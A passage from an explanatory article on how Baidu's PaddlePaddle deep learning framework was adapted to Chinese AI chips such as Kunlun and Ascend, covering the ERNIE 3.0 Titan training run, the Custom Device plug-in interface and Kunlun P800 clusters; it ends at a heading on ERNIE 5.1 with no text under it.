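# Baidu PaddlePaddle and its adaptation to Chinese AI chips

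## Early work on Kunlun and Huawei chips, 2016–2021

PaddlePaddle is a deep learning framework, software that engineers use to write, train and run neural networks. Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, built it for its own engineers and released it as open source in 2016. It does the same job as PyTorch, which began at Meta and is now used by most AI researchers. Like PyTorch, PaddlePaddle was originally developed on graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Baidu and several Chinese chipmakers have since adapted it to also run on Chinese accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. In the first big trial, in 2021, Baidu trained a language model with 260 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns) partly on Huawei chips.

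### From a line of Python to a chip

A framework treats a neural network as a long series of arithmetic steps on arrays of numbers. Each array is called a tensor, and each step, such as a matrix multiplication, is called an operator. *End-to-End Adaptive Distributed Training on PaddlePaddle* (Ao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the network as a graph, with operators at the vertices and tensors passing along the edges.

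When a line of Python multiplies a batch of inputs by a matrix of weights, the framework works out the shape of the result and reserves memory for it on the chip. It then selects a kernel, the program that carries out this operator on this type of chip, and launches it by placing it in the chip's queue of work. In training, the framework also keeps many intermediate results, because a second pass runs backwards through the graph and uses them to calculate how each weight should change. An optimizer then changes the weights, and the running averages it keeps for every weight also take up memory.

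A backend is the part of a framework that serves one type of chip. It contains the kernels and the code for managing memory, launching kernels and communicating between chips. Large language models need this communication because they are too big for a single chip. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes a Chinese model of 200 billion parameters that took about 750 GB to store and several times that to train, at a time when processors had 30 to 40 GB. Zeng and colleagues split its 64 layers into 16 successive stages, the matrices inside each layer into 8 slices, and each batch of text into 16 parts, which required 16 × 8 × 16, or 2,048, chips. Each split adds communication between chips, and those that hold slices of the same matrix must add up their partial results before the next operator can start. Zeng and colleagues therefore kept those slices inside one server, where the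 links are fastest.

Two ratios measure how efficiently a cluster trains a model. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of a chip's theoretical peak arithmetic that goes into the model's own calculations during training, and it largely determines how long a run takes. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would take 28 days on 2,048 Nvidia V100 GPUs running at 50% of peak. At 25%, it would take eight weeks. Scaling efficiency is a cluster's throughput as a share of what it would be if every added chip contributed fully. High scaling efficiency doesn't imply high MFU, because a cluster can scale almost perfectly while every chip in it runs at a tenth of its peak.

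### Why CUDA software does not carry over

Developers wrote most AI software first for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. It consists of a language for writing kernels, a compiler that turns them into instructions for Nvidia's chips, and libraries of tuned kernels and communication routines. Other companies' chips cannot run those instructions, and recompiling the source code for them is rarely enough, because a kernel must be written for a chip's particular layout to run fast.

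*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes the core of Huawei's Ascend chips as having one unit for matrix products, another for element-by-element arithmetic, and a separate engine that moves data between levels of memory. Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is CANN, which supplies a runtime interface (ACL), a library of operators, a graph compiler and a communication library. A researcher's Python code may need few changes to run on top of CANN, but someone has to write the backend between the two, operator by operator.

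Later projects on Ascend chips ran into gaps in that work. *KunPeng* (2025), an ocean model trained on eight Ascend 910B chips, ran Fourier transforms and a common image-sampling function on the CPU because Huawei's library did not properly support them. Yu, who served two large models on 16 Ascend 910s, had to apply twelve patches to Huawei's plug-in for the serving software and called the move from CUDA "far from a recompile". Both projects used PyTorch-based software rather than PaddlePaddle, and Yu was running finished models, not training them. But they came four and five years after Baidu's first large run on Ascend, and the software of 2021 was presumably rougher.

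*MindVL* (2025), a report on training image-and-text models on Ascend, concludes from such difficulties that Ascend needs a dedicated framework, because simply adapting a CUDA-based one takes too many resources and loses too much speed. Huawei has a dedicated framework, called MindSpore. Baidu instead bet that one framework could serve many chips.

### PaddlePaddle, Kunlun and the other chipmakers

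On 1 September 2016, Baidu announced that it would release PaddlePaddle, short for "parallel distributed deep learning", on GitHub at the end of the month (Baidu, 2016). According to eWeek's *Baidu Open-Sources PaddlePaddle Deep Learning Platform*, Baidu had already used the software in a range of its own products, and Andrew Ng, then its chief scientist, promoted it to outside programmers as easy to learn. The pitch did not mention Chinese accelerators.

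Two years later, in July 2018, Baidu introduced its own chip, Kunlun, in two versions, the 818-300 for training and the 818-100 for inference, or running a finished model (Baidu, 2018). Samsung was to make the chips on a 14-nanometre process. ZDNet's *Baidu creates Kunlun silicon for AI* lists 260 trillion operations a second at 100 watts and 512 GB a second of memory bandwidth. Baidu said Kunlun was almost 30 times as fast as an earlier accelerator that it began developing in 2011 on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

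Baidu named PaddlePaddle in the Kunlun announcement as part of the "ecosystem" behind the chip. Baidu's January 2019 slide deck, *PaddlePaddle* (2019), did not yet include Kunlun in the framework's hardware list, which covered ordinary processors, GPUs, signal processors and FPGAs. Four months later, outsiders still knew Kunlun largely from Baidu's announcements. In *Survey and Benchmarking of Machine Learning Accelerators*, Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2019) plotted its claimed performance and could only presume its intended use. By August 2021 the second generation was in production, according to insideHPC's *Baidu Announces Baidu Brain 7.0 and Production of 2nd Gen Kunlun AI* (2021).

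Four families of Chinese accelerator matter in PaddlePaddle's history, each with a short name in its code. Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip subsidiary, makes Kunlun (XPU in the code). Huawei makes Ascend (NPU). Cambricon, which Reuther and colleagues trace to a Chinese university team, makes the MLU. Hygon, a server processor maker that started with designs licensed from the American company AMD, makes the DCU.

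### ERNIE 3.0 Titan on two clusters

PaddlePaddle's first published training run at this scale on Chinese hardware used Huawei's chips rather than Baidu's own. The machine belonged to Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen. The laboratory's Cloud Brain II cluster held 4,096 Ascend 910 chips, according to slides by its director (Gao, 2020, *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System of the Peng Cheng Cloud*). Each chip had a peak of 256 teraFLOPS (trillion floating-point operations a second) in 16-bit arithmetic, about twice the 125 of Nvidia's V100.

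Huawei's Ascend chips had already performed well with Huawei's own software. Gao lists a result from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, in which 1,024 Ascends trained a standard image classifier in 0.65 minutes, against 0.58 minutes for the same number of Nvidia's newer A100s. Zeng and colleagues had also used 2,048 Ascends and Huawei's MindSpore framework for PanGu-α, which they published in April 2021. It was still unclear whether another company's framework could do as much with the chips.

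ERNIE 3.0 Titan was an awkward model to try it with. Its main body has 48 layers of about 5.4 billion parameters each. Nearly nine tenths of those are in the feed-forward block, which Baidu made 16 times as wide as the layer. Sun and colleagues explain that widening the whole layer would have made the output table hard to fit into a server with eight 32 GB cards, so memory limits partly determined the model's shape. Two small networks sit on top of the main body, one for understanding text and one for generating it. They are 768 units wide, compared with 12,288 for the main body, so a square weight matrix in them has 1/256 as many entries.

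Sun and colleagues put the storage for GPT-3's parameters and optimizer at 2.1 terabytes. At the same rate per parameter, Titan would need about 3.1 terabytes, enough to fill nearly a hundred 32 GB cards before storing any intermediate results. PaddlePaddle combined four ways of dividing the load. Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different groups of chips. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices within a layer. Data parallelism trains several copies of the model on different batches of text, and sharding divides the optimizer's data among chips that would otherwise each store the same copy.

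Baidu trained the model on V100s in its own clusters and on Ascend 910s at Peng Cheng Laboratory. Training on the Ascend chips required three main adaptations.

The engineers first had to choose how to connect PaddlePaddle to CANN, Huawei's software for its chips. CANN offered a graph engine, which takes in a whole network and compiles it. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes translating a framework's abstract graph into optimized instructions for the chip as a central function of CANN. Baidu instead chose ACL, a lower-level interface that lets a framework call operators directly. Sun and colleagues say it did so because ACL made the best use of PaddlePaddle's four-way parallelism and its imperative style, in which each line of Python takes effect as it runs. Giving the whole graph to Huawei's compiler would presumably have removed much of the control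 that this parallelism relied on. The drawback of ACL, in principle, is that the framework has to launch operators one at a time and loses some of the optimization that a compiler can do across them.

The next problem was that tensors in a language model can change shape from batch to batch, because sentences vary in length. Sun and colleagues found that the Ascend 910 was strong in pure 16-bit arithmetic but weak on small or changing shapes, and they converted dynamic shapes into static ones. The usual method is to pad every text to a common length with blank tokens, which wastes some arithmetic but keeps the dimensions the same for every kernel call. The image classifier in Gao's benchmark avoids this problem because its training images are normally all the same size, which may partly explain why Ascend came so close to the A100 there. Yu reports that the 2026 software for running models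 on Ascend still leaves the compiled path when a shape is outside the prepared set.

Baidu's adaptation with the clearest effect was to redistribute the layers among the pipeline stages to suit the Ascends, because of the small networks on top. Launching a kernel takes some time no matter how little arithmetic the kernel does. In a layer 12,288 units wide, the calculation takes long enough to hide the launch time, but in a layer 768 units wide it does not, and launches took longer on Ascend than on the GPUs. A pipeline runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so a division of layers that was balanced on V100s left most of an Ascend pipeline idle while the stages with the small layers finished.

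Ao and colleagues describe how PaddlePaddle decided how to divide a neural network across a cluster. It recorded the speed and memory of each device and the bandwidth of each link, and used a cost model to estimate how long a given division would take. The model used measured times for computation, because an operator's speed depends on the kernel and the chip in ways too complex for a formula. It used formulas for communication, because measuring would have tied up the whole cluster. When the operators are measured again on a new chip, the same procedure can favour a different layout.

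### What the numbers measure

Both papers report the gain from the new layout, and Ao and colleagues label the old one "same as GPUs".

| Layout | Ascend 910s | Copies of the model | Batch size | Throughput against the GPU layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as GPUs | 392 | 1 | 512 | 1 |
| Adapted to Ascend | 480 | 1 | 512 | 2.19 |
| Same as GPUs | 1,568 | 4 | 2,048 | 1 |
| Adapted to Ascend | 1,920 | 4 | 2,048 | 2.17 |

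The number of chips rose 22%, from 392 to 480, while throughput rose by a factor of 2.19 at the same batch size, a gain of about 1.8 times per chip (2.19 / 1.22). The chip counts are 49 × 8 and 60 × 8, which would fit a pipeline lengthened by eleven groups of eight chips, though neither paper gives the split. The gain is large for a change that altered neither the chip nor the mathematics of the model, but the starting point was poor because it used a GPU layout unchanged on Ascend. A team unable to rearrange its layers would have had to accept the full loss of throughput.

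Baidu's most prominent figure, given in the abstract of Ao and colleagues' paper, is 91.7% weak scalability on "thousands of AI processors". The actual number was 1,920. In weak scaling, the workload grows with the cluster. Here 480 chips held one copy of the model and processed 512 samples per step, while 1,920 chips held four copies and processed 2,048. If the 480-chip run is the baseline, as the table suggests, 91.7% means that throughput rose by a factor of 3.67, compared with 4 for perfect scaling, and that each step took about 9% longer because the four copies had to exchange their results.

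That is a respectable result for the network and the communication software, but it shows very little about how fully each chip was used. The adapted layout was 2.19 times as fast as the unadapted one at the small size and 2.17 times as fast at the large size. The unadapted layout must therefore have scaled slightly better, at about 92.5%, even though it got less than half as much work out of each chip.

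The Ascend 910 and the V100 cannot be compared on this evidence, because the papers report utilization only for Nvidia chips. Ao and colleagues trained a GPT model of 146 billion parameters on 512 V100s and reached 60.82 teraFLOPS per GPU, or 48.65% of the theoretical peak. For Ascend, they give only the ratios above, without absolute throughput or a share of peak. The V100 figure also would not apply to Titan on V100s, because GPT lacks the small top layers that caused the trouble. An Ascend 910 at a quarter of its peak would have matched a V100 at half of its peak, but no published result rules out Ascend utilization well above or below a quarter.

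The division of work between the clusters is just as unclear, because Sun and colleagues do not report how many training steps ran on each, or for how long. They note that the model was still in training when they published its test results. So the run shows that PaddlePaddle could train a model of this size on close to two thousand Ascends at a steady pace. The papers do not show whether it could have trained such a model from start to finish on Ascend alone.

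Public accounts were less complete. Peng Cheng Laboratory and Baidu presented the model on 8 December 2021 as PCL-BAIDU Wenxin. Synced's *Peng Cheng Laboratory & Baidu Release PCL-BAIDU Wenxin* (2021) credits Cloud Brain II and PaddlePaddle but does not mention the V100s.

The launch came ten months before the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Baidu was also using Nvidia hardware for the same model, so those controls cannot have prompted the work. Much of the work was specific to one chip and one unusual model. A plug-in interface that let chipmakers connect their own hardware came later.

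## The partner programme and the plug-in interface, 2020–2025

Baidu was signing up chipmakers before it trained Titan. On 20 May 2020 the British company Graphcore, which makes an accelerator called the IPU, joined what Baidu called PaddlePaddle's hardware ecosystem. The two companies also agreed to help set common industry standards, according to *Graphcore joins Baidu PaddlePaddle Hardware Ecosystem* (Lu, 2020). A year later Baidu's chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, said that 22 Chinese and foreign hardware makers were adapting their products with Baidu, according to *百度飞桨* (张, 2021), a report for the news site Huanqiu.

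Support for a chip could mean different things. In December 2021 Graphcore announced that PaddlePaddle now "fully supports" the IPU for both training and inference. *Baidu PaddlePaddle now fully supported by Graphcore IPU* (Jin, 2021) describes a test that ran BERT-Base, a language model with about 110 million parameters, on a system of 16 IPUs. Titan, a model Baidu announced the same month, had more than 2,000 times as many parameters.

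### The Hardware Ecosystem Co-Creation Program

In May 2022, at its WAVE SUMMIT developer conference, Baidu grouped these partnerships under one name, the Hardware Ecosystem Co-Creation Program. Members signed up for joint research and development, shared promotion and resources, business opportunities and training (Gu, 2022, *Arm and Baidu PaddlePaddle Build an AI Ecosystem Together*). Arm, whose processor designs are in most phones, had already assigned engineers to work with PaddlePaddle's core team on making trained models run faster on Arm processors.

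In *Imagination Joins Baidu PaddlePaddle "Hardware Ecosystem Co-Creation Program"* (2022), Imagination Technologies, another British processor designer, was more specific about the products, promising a "Model Zoo" of ready-made models tuned for its designs and training courses with a joint certificate. The collection came out as open source that September, with models for classifying images, dividing them into regions and finding objects in them, according to Imagination Technologies' *Imagination and Baidu PaddlePaddle create open-source machine learning library for Model Zoo* (2022). Such work is useful to companies that make cameras or cars but has little to do with training large language models.

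By November 2022 the programme had grown from 13 members to 28, according to EBICS's *12 hardware manufacturers released the flying paddle ecological distribution*, a rough English version of Baidu's announcement ("flying paddle" is a literal translation of PaddlePaddle's Chinese name). Some of the growth may have come from existing partners joining under the new name, since 22 hardware makers were already working with Baidu in 2021.

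Baidu also announced that 12 manufacturers had released their own distributions of PaddlePaddle, which package it with the software that a particular chip needs. EBICS names seven of them, including Nvidia, Arm, Graphcore, Kunlun and "Cambium", which is presumably Cambricon. Nvidia was therefore a partner less than two months after the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's best chips to China. The package described in NVIDIA's *PaddlePaddle Release 22.12* combines Nvidia's version of the PaddlePaddle source code with CUDA 11.8, the cuDNN library of tuned kernels, the NCCL library for communication between GPUs and about a dozen other components, all in versions chosen to work together. A user assembling an equivalent set by hand for a less common chip could easily lose days to mismatched versions.

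Baidu opened a section of AI Studio, its online programming service, where developers who did not own a Chinese accelerator could try one. The DCU was the first available.

It is unclear whether the programme still exists under its original name. In 2025 the South Korean chip designer DEEPX signed what Semiconductor Digest calls a "PaddlePaddle Technology Ecosystem Partnership". Much like the original programme, it provides for joint products, shared marketing and models compiled for DEEPX's chip, a low-power one for robots, drones and industrial computers. Baidu therefore still recruits hardware partners, but the number of partners is a poor guide to how many chips can train a large model with PaddlePaddle.

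### How a plug-in connects a chip

After signing a partnership agreement, a chipmaker still needs a backend for its chip. It can write one with Custom Device, PaddlePaddle's plug-in interface, without changing the framework's own code. According to PaddlePaddle's *Custom Device Support*, the developer implements a standard set of functions and compiles them into a library that PaddlePaddle loads. A plug-in consists of a runtime that manages the chip and a collection of kernels that do the arithmetic.

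PaddlePaddle's *CustomDevice Example* demonstrates both with an invented chip called CustomCPU, which is an ordinary processor treated as an accelerator with 1 GB of memory. This makes it easy to see what the interface requires.

When PaddlePaddle starts, it looks in its plug-in folder, or another folder that the user specifies, and loads the library it finds there. It then calls the library's InitPlugin function, which checks that the plug-in and the framework have compatible versions, enters the name "CustomCPU", and fills in a table with the addresses of 20 functions. PaddlePaddle calls one of these functions whenever it uses the chip.

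Some of the functions count and select devices, others reserve and free memory or copy data between the chip and the host computer, and the rest handle streams and events. A stream is a queue of work for the chip, and an event is a marker in the queue that lets other work wait until the chip reaches it. CustomCPU has no real queue, so its stream functions return a success code. On a real accelerator, each of these functions would call the chipmaker's driver software.

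Next, the developer writes the body of each kernel to match a declaration published by PaddlePaddle, which fixes the kernel's inputs and outputs. A registration line then specifies the kernel's operator name, backend name, memory layout and supported number formats. The only kernel in the example is addition, a one-line loop that works for five number formats.

Matrix multiplication would follow the same route. Suppose a user selects CustomCPU and multiplies X, a matrix of 512 × 1,024 numbers, by W, a matrix of 1,024 × 256:

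1. When the user creates X and W, PaddlePaddle calls the plug-in's function for reserving memory and then the one that copies data from the host to the chip.
2. When the user's program reaches the multiplication, PaddlePaddle works out that the result, Y, has 512 × 256 entries. It looks up the kernel filed under matrix multiplication, CustomCPU and the number format of the inputs.
3. The kernel reserves memory for Y and obtains the addresses of X and W. It then calculates each entry of Y as the sum over k of X[i,k] × W[k,j].
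4. If the user prints Y, PaddlePaddle waits for the calculation to finish and calls the function that copies data back to the host.

On CustomCPU, the third step would be three nested loops that perform about 134 million multiplications. On an Ascend chip, the kernel would instead pass the addresses to a tuned routine in Huawei's library, and the speed depends almost entirely on that routine.

Training adds a backward pass. For the multiplication Y = X × W, if G holds the derivatives of the model's error with respect to Y, the derivatives for X are G × Wᵀ and those for W are Xᵀ × G, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns. One multiplication in the model therefore becomes three in training, and the plug-in needs another kernel for the two extra multiplications. If several chips share the work, the plug-in also needs functions that combine their results.

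### What "more than 30 interfaces" leaves out

According to PaddlePaddle's *3.0 Beta Release Note*, published in mid-2024, a chipmaker has to adapt only "more than 30 interfaces" for a new chip to train, compress and run large models. The note does not list them. PaddlePaddle's *Custom Runtime* lists all 64 functions that the runtime part of a plug-in can provide and marks 14 of them as required.

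| Purpose | Functions listed | Required | Provided by CustomCPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Memory | 22 | 2 | 7 |
| Streams | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Events | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Communication between chips | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Performance measurement | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 64 | 14 | 20 |

The 14 required functions are too few for practical use, as they do not even include copying data to the chip. CustomCPU's 20 functions plus the 13 for communication make 33, so "more than 30" may refer to roughly that set, which would be a reasonable minimum for training on several chips. However, CustomCPU lacks three of the functions marked as required, those that report the chip's computing capability and its runtime and driver versions, so one of the two documentation pages is probably out of date.

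Whichever functions Baidu meant, the figure almost certainly covers the runtime but not the kernels, which are most of the work. There can be many kernels to write. PaddlePaddle's *支持算子* ("supported operators") lists 278 operators even for Paddle Lite, a smaller engine that runs finished models on phones and similar devices. A single language model uses only a fraction of these, but a general-purpose backend has to cover most of what researchers might write, and for training it also needs the backward versions.

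Each kernel also has to support the number formats that models use. Large-model training mostly uses BF16, a 16-bit format that covers about the same range of values as the usual 32-bit one. CustomCPU's addition kernel does not support it. For Kunlun, the PaddlePaddle beta notes list 20 separate code changes that add BF16 to operators or related functions. Baidu had been designing Kunlun chips for at least six years by then, and its engineers were still adding BF16 to basic operations such as subtraction and division.

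The plug-ins for Ascend and Cambricon needed the same kind of maintenance. In June 2024, the *Pull requests* page of *PaddleCustomDevice*, PaddlePaddle's shared repository of plug-in code, listed a fix to Ascend's kernels for picking entries out of a tensor and a faster kernel for resizing images. A Cambricon developer was updating attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the words in a text to each other, because an underlying interface had changed. The repository's running count of changes and issues was then 1,288. It has since passed 2,500, and the newest entry is a fix to the plug-in for MetaX, a Chinese GPU maker.

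If a plug-in has no kernel for an operator, PaddlePaddle can sometimes run that operator on the host's processor. This keeps the program working, but the data has to move to the host and back. The fallback can also introduce errors, and the beta notes include a fix for a wrong memory address after one such case. The number of interfaces is therefore an even weaker guide to performance, because a chip can appear to support a model while the host does part of the calculation.

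### Generating kernels with a compiler

PaddlePaddle's compiler, CINN, lets chipmakers write fewer kernels by hand. A chipmaker supplies a code generator for its chip, also as a plug-in, and CINN uses it to produce kernels automatically.

CINN first merges neighbouring operators where it can. Suppose a model adds two tensors, multiplies the result by a third and applies a simple function to every entry. With separate kernels, the chip writes each intermediate tensor to memory and reads it back for the next step. A merged kernel does all three steps while each entry is still in the processor, which reduces memory traffic and saves two kernel launches. CINN then divides the merged calculation into blocks that suit the chip's memory, and the code generator translates it into a program for that chip.

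CINN could have eased two of the problems with the Titan run on Ascend chips. By merging operators, it would have reduced the number of slow kernel launches. It can also keep a dimension, such as sentence length, as a symbol instead of fixing every tensor shape, and compile separate versions for different ranges of its values. Because CINN is part of PaddlePaddle, Baidu's engineers could in principle also have let a compiler combine operators while keeping control of the parallelism.

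The published results are more limited than the design. PaddlePaddle's notes say that CINN and automatic merging made Meta's Llama 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion run 30% faster, but do not attribute the gain to any Chinese chip. The same notes list four code changes that separate CINN's general logic from hardware details so that "domestic hardware" takes less work to adapt. That part of the compiler was evidently still unfinished. The sections on Kunlun, Hygon and the plug-ins do not mention CINN.

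A code generator is also hard to write, and its developers need to know the chip in as much detail as people who write kernels by hand. They save work by applying that knowledge once to many operators. Chipmakers will probably continue to write kernels by hand for the most computationally intensive operators, such as matrix multiplication and attention, as Nvidia does.

### Four chips compared

Ascend and Cambricon chips use the plug-in interface, but the backends for Kunlun and Hygon are part of PaddlePaddle's own code, and the release notes have a separate section for each of those two. This is unsurprising for Kunlun, since Baidu controls both the chip and the framework. Hygon's DCU runs software written for AMD's GPU platform, whose programming language closely resembles CUDA, so PaddlePaddle can reuse much of its Nvidia code. That may be why Hygon's section in the beta notes lists only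 two new features.

| Chip | Connection to PaddlePaddle | Additions in 3.0 Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Kunlun (XPU) | Part of the framework | A faster attention kernel, BF16 for many operators, more ways to divide training among chips |
| Hygon (DCU) | Part of the framework | Support for the K100 model, complex numbers, several merged operators |
| Ascend (NPU) | Plug-in | BF16 communication and memory statistics, shared with other plug-ins |
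| Cambricon (MLU) | Plug-in | The same shared additions as Ascend |

With 3.0 Beta, PaddlePaddle also began to publish daily builds for all four chips. These matter most for the plug-ins, because a daily build would reveal by the next morning that a change in PaddlePaddle had broken one. The plug-ins' runtime functions use a C interface designed to stay compatible between versions, but their kernels link directly to the framework's C++ code, so a change in PaddlePaddle can presumably break them.

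Users see little of this difference. In PaddleX, a toolkit of ready-made models for tasks such as reading text in images, they change only the device name to switch chips. PaddlePaddle's *PaddleX Multi-Devices Usage Guide* gives a training command in which "npu:0,1,2,3" selects four Ascend chips, and replacing "npu" with "mlu", "xpu" or "dcu" selects another make. However, the choice of models within a make can be narrow. PaddlePaddle's installation guide for Ascend covers only the 910B, not the original 910 on which Baidu trained Titan.

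The four chips do not support the same models. PaddleX's Ascend list has 15 image classifiers from the CLIP, ConvNeXt and older MobileNet families before MobileNetV3. PaddlePaddle's *PaddleX Model List (Kunlun XPU)* starts with MobileNetV3, and its *PaddleX Model List (Hygon DCU)* starts with the ResNet family, which comes later in the order. If all three lists follow the same order, as they appear to, Ascend has the widest choice of image classifiers and Hygon the narrowest. Cambricon is harder to rank because PaddlePaddle's *寒武纪 MLU 验证模型* ("verified models for Cambricon MLU") uses a different order. It marks the ResNet, MobileNetV3 and PPLCNet families as working for both training and inference.

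These lists don't include speed measurements. Cambricon's list shows only that a model passed an accuracy check. The accuracy figures in the others seem to describe the model in general rather than its performance on a particular chip, since one version of MobileNetV3 scores 69.2% on both Kunlun and Ascend. The models are also small. The largest of those early classifiers in the Ascend list takes up about 1 GB, while Titan's parameters alone would need 520 GB in a 16-bit format.

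A chip supported in PaddleX is also not necessarily supported in Baidu's other toolkits. PaddleScience's *Multi-Device Support*, which covers models for physics and other sciences, has columns for Nvidia and three Chinese makes, Hygon, MetaX and Taichu, but none for Kunlun, Ascend or Cambricon. Someone has to adapt and test each model on each chip, and in PaddlePaddle's *Contributing Models* Baidu invites outside developers to help.

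The beta notes allow a rough comparison of Kunlun and Nvidia support for large language models. Kunlun gained a kernel for FlashAttention, a method that calculates attention in blocks to save memory. Nvidia already had one, which developers extended in the same release to newer GPUs and a more efficient form of attention. Kunlun also gained an attention operator for running Llama 2, about a year after Meta published that model. By then, developers were adding support to Nvidia's version of the operator for compressing the data that a model stores about earlier text. Kunlun was at least one release behind on both features. The notes are too general about Ascend and Cambricon for a similar estimate.

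The gap in speed is harder to judge. For Nvidia GPUs, PaddlePaddle reports how much individual changes sped up the training of whole models. Merging the steps of one function, for example, gave a 9% gain on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and overlapping communication with calculation gave 2% to 3% on large models. For the four Chinese chips, the notes describe many operators as faster but give no training speeds.

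## Training large models on Kunlun clusters, 2025–2026

The evidence for large-scale training on Chinese chips has to come from the models that Baidu has trained. The strength of this evidence depends on which chips and framework Baidu used for each model, and for which stage of training. In pre-training, the first stage, a model starts from random numbers and learns from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Post-training, which includes fine-tuning, then adjusts the model, usually with far less data. A company that says it trained a model on its own chips may mean either stage.

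### The P800 and its clusters

Baidu's Kunlun clusters of this period use the P800. Baidu's quick-start guide to fine-tuning one of its language models on Kunlun shows the status display of a machine with eight of these cards. Each card has 96 GB of memory, a 96 MB cache and a power limit of 400 watts. That is more memory than Baidu's guides for the same model assume on Nvidia's GPUs (80 GB) or Huawei's Ascend chips (64 GB). The display does not include the chip's peak arithmetic speed, which is needed to calculate its model FLOPs utilization (MFU).

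In April 2025 Baidu switched on a cluster of about 30,000 P800s. At eight cards per machine, that is 3,750 machines with 2.9 million GB of accelerator memory in total, and the accelerators alone could draw 12 megawatts. The cluster's size does not show that all the chips worked on one model. Baidu has also built smaller clusters for customers. In May 2026 its executive vice president Shen Dou said it had delivered several clusters of 10,000 P800s since 2025, according to 东方财富网's *百度明年上市1024卡超节点，称支持五万亿参数模型训练* (2026).

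### ERNIE 4.5 and ERNIE 5.0

Baidu reports that PaddlePaddle reached 47% MFU in pre-training the largest language model in its ERNIE 4.5 family, released in 2025. That is close to the 48.65% that Ao and colleagues reached on 512 Nvidia V100s in 2021, and it was almost certainly also measured on Nvidia chips. Baidu's *ERNIE-4.5-300B-A47B Pre-Training* mentions no other make of chip. It calls for at least 96 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and provides a launch script for 2,016 GPUs.

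The model has 300 billion parameters but uses only 47 billion of them for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so many of its layers contain several alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the cluster has to store every expert.

The MFU figure allows an estimate of training time. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, or about 282 billion operations per token for this model. If the 47% refers to the H800's 16-bit peak of about 990 teraFLOPS, 2,016 H800s would process about 3.3 million tokens a second, or a trillion tokens in three and a half days. Baidu has published neither an MFU nor an absolute training speed for a P800 cluster, so nobody outside the company can do the same calculation for one.

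ERNIE 5.0 is a trillion-parameter model for text, images, video and audio. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) says that Baidu's ERNIE team built the training on PaddlePaddle and the infrastructure of ERNIE 4.5, but the infrastructure section doesn't name the chip model or give the MFU. The software it describes strongly suggests that the team used Nvidia GPUs. The team wrote a memory allocator on top of CUDA's virtual memory management and used DeepEP, a library from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that moves data between experts on Nvidia GPUs. The section also refers to the machines as "GPU nodes" and never mentions Kunlun.

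Much of the ERNIE team's work went into fitting the model into memory. The team split matrices four ways, layers into 12 stages and experts across 64 devices. It also stored intermediate results in FP8, an 8-bit number format that takes half the space of BF16. PaddlePaddle moved some of those results elsewhere only when a device was about to run out of memory. Some of these methods could carry over to other chips. But ERNIE 4.5 and 5.0 show how well PaddlePaddle trains on Nvidia hardware, and the CUDA-based parts would need a Kunlun counterpart.

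### Qianfan-VL on 5,000 P800s

*Qianfan-VL* (2025), by the Qianfan team in Baidu's cloud division, gives the most detailed account of training on Kunlun. It describes three models that read images and text, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The team trained all of them on P800s, using more than 5,000 for a single job, about a sixth of the 30,000-card cluster.

The two larger models started from the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 and the smallest from those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and all three took their image encoder from the existing model InternViT. The team first trained only the small network connecting the image encoder to the language model, on 100 billion tokens. It then trained all the parameters on 2.66 trillion tokens of general data and 0.32 trillion of specialized data, such as documents and mathematics, followed by a billion tokens of instructions. Three trillion tokens is far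 more than ordinary fine-tuning uses, and the run placed the same kind of load on the cluster as pre-training would, although the models had already learned most of their language on other companies' hardware.

The results suggest that the P800s calculated correctly. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 94.75% on DocVQA, a test of reading documents, against 95.75% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B. It scored higher than Alibaba's model on a test of mathematics with images, by 78.6% to 73.9%, but much lower on MMMU, a broader test of university-level knowledge, by 58.3% to 65.8%. The team attributes the MMMU gap to the model's training data.

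The P800's communication units are physically separate from its matrix multiplication units, which helps in large clusters. On a GPU, the two kinds of work compete for some of the same resources. The Qianfan team used this separation to run communication and computation at the same time. When several chips share a layer, each often holds only part of the input and must collect the rest from the others in a step called AllGather. The team split this data into blocks and sent them through a separate queue, which it calls a bypass stream, so that a chip could multiply one block while the next was on its way instead of waiting for all the data to arrive.

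Suppose each of eight blocks takes 2 milliseconds to transfer and 3 to multiply. Doing one step at a time takes 8 × (2 + 3) = 40 milliseconds. With overlap, each block after the first transfers while the previous one is being multiplied, so the total falls to 2 + 8 × 3 = 26 milliseconds, or 35% less. The Qianfan team reports a 40% saving on large operations. Overlap can't save more time than the shorter of the two steps takes, so if the whole saving came from overlap, data transfer must previously have taken at least 40% of the time.

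The team also kept pipeline idle time below 5%. In a pipeline of p stages that handles m small batches per step, the idle share is (p − 1) / (m + p − 1), so even a four-stage pipeline needs more than 57 small batches to stay below 5%. With these and other measures, scaling efficiency stayed above 90% on more than 5,000 cards. The paper does not give the baseline cluster's size, tokens per second or the length of the run.

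It is also unclear whether the Qianfan team used PaddlePaddle. The paper's infrastructure section names no framework, and the acknowledgements thank the teams behind Kunlun and Baige, Baidu's platform for managing AI clusters, but not PaddlePaddle's. Llama, Qwen and InternViT all came from developers who work in PyTorch, so the team may well have used PyTorch-based software. *Qianfan-VL* is good evidence for the chip and its network, but without further information it isn't evidence for PaddlePaddle.

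### ERNIE 5.1 and the ten-thousand-card figures

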